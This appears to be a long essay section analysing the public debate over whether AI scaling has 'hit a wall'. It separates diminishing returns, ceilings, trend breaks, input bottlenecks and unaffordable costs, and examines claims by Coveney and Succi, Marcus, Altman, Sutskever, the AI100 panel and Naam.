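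Sinha and colleagues justify measuring task length on the grounds that employers often pay people for their time. This is a good reason to value a two-hour task at twice as much as a one-hour task, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily worth twice as much, because its value depends on how much work comes in tasks of each length. If an economy spent equal amounts on tasks of one to ten hours, ten to 100 hours and 100 to 1,000 hours, each tenfold increase in the horizon would open up the same amount of paid work. The monetary value would then grow only logarithmically with compute, even if the horizon grew as the 1.44th power of compute. If most spending went on the longest projects, the value could rise much faster.

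There is some more direct evidence, but not much. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Their employers evidently expect a benefit, but the bills don't measure what the work was worth. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. OpenAI also warns in it that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

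Counting only finished work can hide progress completely. In one of METR's newer tasks, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. But within a year, the ratings had risen from "clearly below the bar" for every model to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

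## The arguments on each side and where they miss each other

People who make public statements about scaling seldom specify an input, a measure or a curve. They usually rely on one of two short arguments. Argument A is popular with sceptics:

1. Each added unit of compute improves models by less than the one before.
2. Therefore, scaling has hit a wall.

Argument B is popular with AI companies:

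1. The scaling law still holds.
2. Therefore, progress will continue.

A's premise is true, B's may well be, and the two are compatible. If a power law holds, returns have been falling since the first unit of compute, so anyone who accepts B's premise must also accept A's. At least one of the arguments must be invalid, because otherwise a single scaling law would imply both that scaling is finished and that it will keep delivering progress.

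### The premises missing from A

Diminishing returns imply a hard wall only if performance is also close to a ceiling, the scaling trend breaks, or further progress costs more than anyone will pay.

The usual scaling law does include a limit, in the form of a minimum loss. But we can't tell from diminishing returns how close that minimum is, and it doesn't necessarily limit what a model can do.

A break in the trend would be enough to make the case by itself. The evidence for a break is a result that misses a forecast, and the forecast already allows for diminishing returns, so anyone with good evidence of a break doesn't need A's premise.

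Cost is the most promising addition, because each further gain requires multiplying the compute. But applying it requires both the price of the next gain and its value to whoever pays, and people rarely give either. A gain that is unaffordable now may also become affordable later. Suppose the next worthwhile model needs 100 times as much compute as anyone will pay for. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more computing performance each year. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would bring the model within budget in about eleven and a half years.

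Better methods would shorten the wait. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from data and from models multiply, efficiency nearly doubled each year. Combined with the hardware trend, that cuts the wait to about four and a half years. This estimate is rough because they used small models and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. But a cost that nobody will pay today becomes a permanent wall only if hardware and efficiency both stop improving.

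### The premises missing from B

A scaling law predicts the loss a developer will reach with a given amount of compute, but not whether anyone will supply that compute. If spending stopped growing, progress would slow to about a quarter of its current pace even if the law still held. B therefore depends on the premise that inputs will keep growing.

It also needs a measure that tracks what people care about, because the scaling law predicts loss, which is usually not what people mean by "progress." A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, and loss can keep falling while nothing useful improves.

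The claim that scaling will continue to hold needs more support than evidence that it still holds. In November 2024, TIME reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believed scaling would probably continue because he had so often seen people raise objections at each stage. The failure of past objections is some evidence for his view, but only weak evidence against a data shortage, which becomes more likely as developers use more data.

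In the same article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said that researchers have to find different innovations each time they scale up tenfold. If he is right, the smooth curve partly reflects engineers solving a new problem at each scale, and anyone who extends it assumes that they will solve the next one. Erdil didn't expect this to slow AI progress overall.

### Coveney and Succi: the exponent is too small

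*The wall confronting large language models* (2025), by the scientific computing specialists Coveney and Succi, supplies argument A's missing premise about cost, with numbers.

The argument starts from computer simulation, where the error is the distance from the true answer and falls as a power of the resources used. A standard grid method, which divides space into cells, has an exponent of 2 divided by the number of dimensions. In one dimension the exponent is 2, but in 100 dimensions it is 0.02, which is too small to be practical. For such high-dimensional problems, scientists use Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average by random sampling. Their exponent is one half in any number of dimensions, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. Researchers already find that rate hard to work with.

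Coveney and Succi then treat the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' study as the same kind of error. The exponents there are all below 0.1, so they use 0.1 as a generous estimate. At that exponent, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 for compute, it takes 10²⁰ times. They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

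They don't claim that the scaling law has failed, and they report no sign that overfitting breaks it over nearly six orders of magnitude. They also give language models some credit by comparing them with grid methods. A passage of 100 ten-letter words is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where a grid method would need hundredth-order accuracy to reach an exponent of 0.1. They call that unimaginable.

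The paper formally defines the wall in its title as a change in the sign of the exponent, after which more resources make results worse. Its example is estimating the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until the computer's rounding errors dominate, and then the estimate gets worse. By this definition, the paper describes language models as "wall-free, for now". It calls the debate about whether scaling will hit a wall "comparatively marginal", because the exponents are already too small to be sustainable. A ceiling like developer B's wouldn't count as a wall either, because the score approaches 30 without ever getting worse.

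The wall in the title is thus an unaffordable cost. This is a much better argument than the bare version of A, but it depends on treating loss as an error, which Coveney and Succi admit is "not entirely correct". Unlike an error, loss isn't necessarily best at zero, and they note that pushing it too low can make a model worse. They call loss a "pseudo-metric" and warn that a falling loss doesn't necessarily indicate success. By the same reasoning, a slowly falling loss doesn't necessarily indicate failure, though they don't draw that conclusion.

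Their numbers also depend on fitting a power law with no floor. Under the usual formula, which has a floor, no amount of compute could cut Chinchilla's loss tenfold. A more sensible measure is the excess loss above that floor. With Pearce and Song's exponents of 0.178 and 0.155, cutting it tenfold takes about 415,000 or 2.8 million times the compute. That is still thousands of times the increase that Monte Carlo needs, so a weaker version of the comparison holds, but the figure of 10²⁰ does not.

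Coveney and Succi's conclusion is about reliability, so error rates on actual tasks would be better evidence than loss. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, GPT-5's implied error rate was about a fifth of Claude 4 Sonnet's. At an exponent of 0.1, a fivefold cut in errors should take nearly ten million times the resources, and the two models certainly didn't differ by that much. Coveney and Succi exclude reasoning models from their analysis, so the result doesn't refute their claim about plain language models, but it suggests that developers can get past the obstacle by changing the method.

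Their evidence about plain models also has a problem. They write that GPT-4.5 brought no substantial gains in mathematics or science, but by OpenAI's figures it was well ahead of GPT-4o in both.

Coveney and Succi propose a remedy in which the language model suggests answers and other components evaluate them. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, its attempts are independent, and a checker catches every wrong answer. Each extra attempt halves the chance that all attempts fail, so a tenfold cut in failures takes three or four more attempts instead of ten billion times the resources. Where no such checker exists, as in much of law or medicine, their worry about reliability is harder to answer.

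They also offer a theory of why the exponents are so small. Neural networks produce outputs in which extreme values are common, so they need far more data to reach the same accuracy, and larger datasets contain more spurious correlations. They present this theory as a likely candidate but don't test it. They also fear that models trained on the output of other models will accumulate errors until more data makes them worse, which would be a wall in their formal sense, though they say models haven't reached that point. Kim and colleagues found the opposite at a small scale, where a model trained partly on text from other models did better.

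In their closing illustration, information grows as the 0.1 power of data and data doubles every year, so information doubles only every ten years. They correctly describe this as strongly diminishing returns, but information is also growing exponentially, at about 7% a year, with no limit as long as the data keeps doubling.

### What Marcus, Sutskever and Altman said

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has been warning of a wall since March 2022, when he published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), a commentary for Fortune, reprints that article's two central paragraphs. In one, he argues that predicting words "is not tantamount to the kind of deep comprehension true AI would require". In the other, he calls scaling laws mere observations that, like Moore's law, "might not hold forever".

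Marcus is objecting to B here. He questions the measure and points out that the law could break. Neither paragraph concerns falling returns or supports the present tense of his title, since the possibility of a future break doesn't show that the law has already failed.

The replies he quotes were about the title. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." In these replies, neither man defended word prediction as a measure of comprehension or denied that scaling laws are only observations.

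According to Obsolete, Marcus argued in April 2024 that language models were hitting diminishing returns. That November, after the reports about OpenAI's Orion, he posted on X that his predictions had been right. Altman posted in response that "there is no wall".

Marcus and Altman didn't disagree about diminishing returns in this exchange. Marcus asserted that returns were falling, Altman denied that there was a wall, and both would be right under a power law with no nearby floor. Altman didn't dispute diminishing returns in general, either. Three months later he published his rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, which implies diminishing returns.

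Marcus went further when he spoke to TIME. He said developers had made predictions from what they thought were mathematical laws, and "the systems are not meeting them", which is a claim of a break from the predicted trend. He also said that "it seems like we are stuck", which suggests returns close to zero, and that fresh data might have run out, which would be a bottleneck. Each of these three claims could be true without the others, though they are easy to mistake for one.

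An Anthropic spokesperson directly denied the claim of a break, telling TIME, "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". Here the two sides disagreed about the scaling curve itself, but neither published the forecasts and results needed to settle the question.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had another explanation for the disappointment. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he thought their expectations had been so high that they expected AI to write a PhD thesis already. He also noted that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. Another increase of that size would need up to a million GPUs, more than any known cluster had at the time. If so, people were declaring scaling a failure before anyone had tried another increase that large.

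Ilya Sutskever's views carried particular weight because he had been one of the strongest believers in scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist. Reuters reported in November 2024 that he had said results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In the passage, which Obsolete reproduces, "plateaued" is Reuters' paraphrase, and Sutskever's quoted words are milder. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

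A plateau in pretraining would mean a ceiling or a break, but neither claim appears in the quoted words, which are a recommendation to scale something else. Altman had no reason to disagree with that, because OpenAI had just released o1-preview, a model designed to improve with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Sutskever had an interest too, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had less money and compute than its rivals and would benefit if sheer scale mattered less.

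At a conference that October, Noam Brown, one of Altman's researchers, had already described a kind of wall. He asked whether anyone was really going to train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said, "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." This is a claim about cost, and it doesn't imply that any model would perform worse than the scaling curve predicts.

Investors' views are just as hard to pin down from reports. Marcus quotes Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". According to TIME, the firm's co-founders noted that more computing power no longer brought the same improvements in intelligence. The first report describes a ceiling and the second describes diminishing returns, so a reader's idea of what the firm believed would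 depend on which one they saw.

In a Fortune commentary of February 2025, Marcus makes a different claim, that "pure scaling has not worked", meaning that more data and chips had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). His example is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but when Marcus tried it, its answers described an earthquake in Montana that hadn't happened and mislabelled the parts of a bicycle. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, 15 times the compute cuts the loss by about 13%. That law gave no reason to expect such mistakes to disappear, so they aren't evidence that it has broken down.

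They are better evidence against people who thought scale alone would be enough. Marcus names some of them, including Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now!" Here Marcus and his opponents disagree about what scaling can achieve, though they might well accept the same curve. Marcus allows that scaling "may be part of the solution".

His description of new models as "mild improvements" now looks like an understatement. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 60% to near 100% in one year. But reasoning models account for much of the recent progress, so this doesn't refute his claim about scaling data and compute alone. He had also predicted that extra reasoning would help most in maths and coding, where developers can generate large amounts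 of verified data.

### The 2026 versions: AI100 and Naam

A panel of experts assesses the field every five years for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve takeaways. The first is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference. The last is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the past five did.

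The news site TNW put it more dramatically in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Constantin (2026) explains there that developers are short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The study's panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase. The panel is therefore describing a bottleneck and an unaffordable cost. It also forecasts further surprises, which hardly suggests a ceiling on AI.

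Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which hosts AI100, also publishes the AI Index. The first takeaway of this year's edition is that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. The two reports are compatible because the AI Index describes what models can do, while AI100 describes the supply of inputs to one method of improving them. Capability can accelerate while that method becomes harder to use, if other methods compensate.

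Epoch AI disagrees with the panel on the facts and expects the training compute of frontier models to keep growing at its recent pace through 2030. If Epoch's figures are right, compute constraints have not yet slowed the largest training runs. Longer reasoning also uses a lot of compute, so the shift the panel describes would change what companies buy chips for but might not reduce how many they need.

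In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest post from September, Ramez Naam (2026) denies that self-improving AI systems will soon set off runaway growth. On the best current data, he argues, the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. Someone who read only his headings could think he believes scaling will hit a wall, since one section is on "Sharp Diminishing Returns" and another is on how keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

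A simple model shows that a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself is far from a wall. Suppose every improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. If r is at least 1, the chain never dies out. If the loop is five to ten times too weak for that, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the whole chain adds up to 1/(1 − r), or about 1.11 to 1.25, times the original improvement. AI's help would then make progress 11% to 25% larger than the outside inputs could achieve alone, and progress would continue as long as those inputs kept growing.

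Naam's opponents can accept diminishing returns. Ideas also get harder to find in Tadepalli's model, yet progress still accelerated in about half of its simulations. The two sides disagree about how strong the loop is, and Naam says that settling the question will require better data.

His November article on task lengths is about the choice of measure. He criticises METR's trend and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own research. He calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths in that scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. If he is right, the forecast was far too high for this kind of work, but the gap doesn't show whether compute has become less effective.

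The economics blogger Noah Smith, who hosted Naam's post, later summarised it accurately in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) as arguing that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Smith had introduced the post by saying that AI would look godlike by 2040 with or without such an explosion, so he and Naam were never arguing about whether AI would hit a wall.

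### How "poor but predictable" became "a wall"

One reader on the forum LessWrong interpreted Toby Ord less carefully, taking his "poor but predictable" scaling laws as a forecast of a wall. Later in the same notes, the reader goes further and describes the laws as close to a guarantee of "a drastic slowdown and stagnation if they hold".

That last clause is the purest form of argument A because it derives the wall from the scaling law itself. But a power law only determines the resources each gain requires, so whether progress stagnates depends on how quickly those resources grow.

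The reader does supply a missing premise elsewhere, writing that developers have used up most of the economically feasible increases in training compute. So "wall" here means a cost nobody will pay, which is close to what Ord later argued. In the same notes, the reader explains why this might not stop progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold about every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of the economy stays the same. The reader expects "continued immense growth in capabilities" under those conditions.

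If training compute now grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If returns are logarithmic, a drop to 4.2-fold growth would cut yearly progress by about 47%. Developers and investors would care a great deal about that slowdown, but most people wouldn't call it hitting a wall.

### What people still disagree about

Several of these disagreements disappear once each speaker specifies which curve they mean. Marcus's claim that returns are diminishing is compatible with Altman's claim that there is no wall, as is the AI Index's account of accelerating capability with AI100's account of constrained inputs. Naam can consistently believe in sharply diminishing returns and expect rapid progress. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone worded their claims carefully.

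Marcus said that large models in 2024 had missed their forecasts. Anthropic said it had seen no deviation, and OpenAI's Mark Chen later said the same of GPT-4.5. Companies could settle the disagreement by publishing each model's predicted loss, the loss it reached and the compute it used.

AI100's panel and Epoch AI also disagree about how long inputs can keep growing. This dispute is factual too, and we should be able to resolve it over the next few years by seeing whether growth in the largest training runs slows.

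Marcus's original question, what a lower loss is good for, has only been partly answered. Models have progressed much further in mathematics and coding than he expected in early 2025, helped a lot by methods other than pretraining. Their reliability on messy tasks where nothing checks their output is still in doubt, and loss curves can't settle that doubt.

The deepest disagreement is probably the one Altman has with Coveney and Succi, though they have never argued with each other in these terms. Both sides agree that each further gain requires multiplying the resources and that scaling hasn't stopped working. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling is unsustainable, while Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. They differ over the value of the next gain, so a better-fitted scaling law wouldn't bring them closer. Altman thinks that value grows faster than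 any exponential, and Coveney and Succi judge it by the accuracy that science requires.

Here are some common sentences from the debate, with what a speaker commits to by using them:

| Sentence | Claim about the curve | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns are diminishing." | The latest unit of compute helped less than earlier ones. | Is there a ceiling? Does the law still hold? How fast is compute growing? |
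| "Scaling has hit a wall." | None, until the speaker chooses between a ceiling, a bottleneck, a break, a slowdown in inputs and an unaffordable cost. | All of them |
| "There is no wall." | At most, that no ceiling or break has appeared so far. | What will the next gain cost, and will anyone pay? |
| "The scaling law still holds." | New results match the curve fitted to earlier ones. | Will inputs keep growing? Does the measure track anything people want? |
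| "Pretraining has plateaued." | More pretraining compute now adds little or nothing, because of a ceiling or a break. | Did the loss stop falling, or did the product disappoint? Can other methods take over? |
| "The new model improved less than the last one did." | The gain per release fell. | How much more compute did each model use, and what did the law predict? |
| "We are running out of data." | One input will stop growing, which creates a bottleneck. | How much more can better training get from the same data? |
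| "Scaling alone won't produce AGI." | None. This concerns what a lower loss can achieve. | How far can scaling go in combination with other methods? |
| "AI progress is accelerating." | Yearly gains are rising on some measure. | Did returns improve, or did inputs grow faster? |
| "No intelligence explosion is coming." | AI's contribution to its own improvement is too weak to sustain growth by itself. | How fast will progress be with growing outside inputs? |
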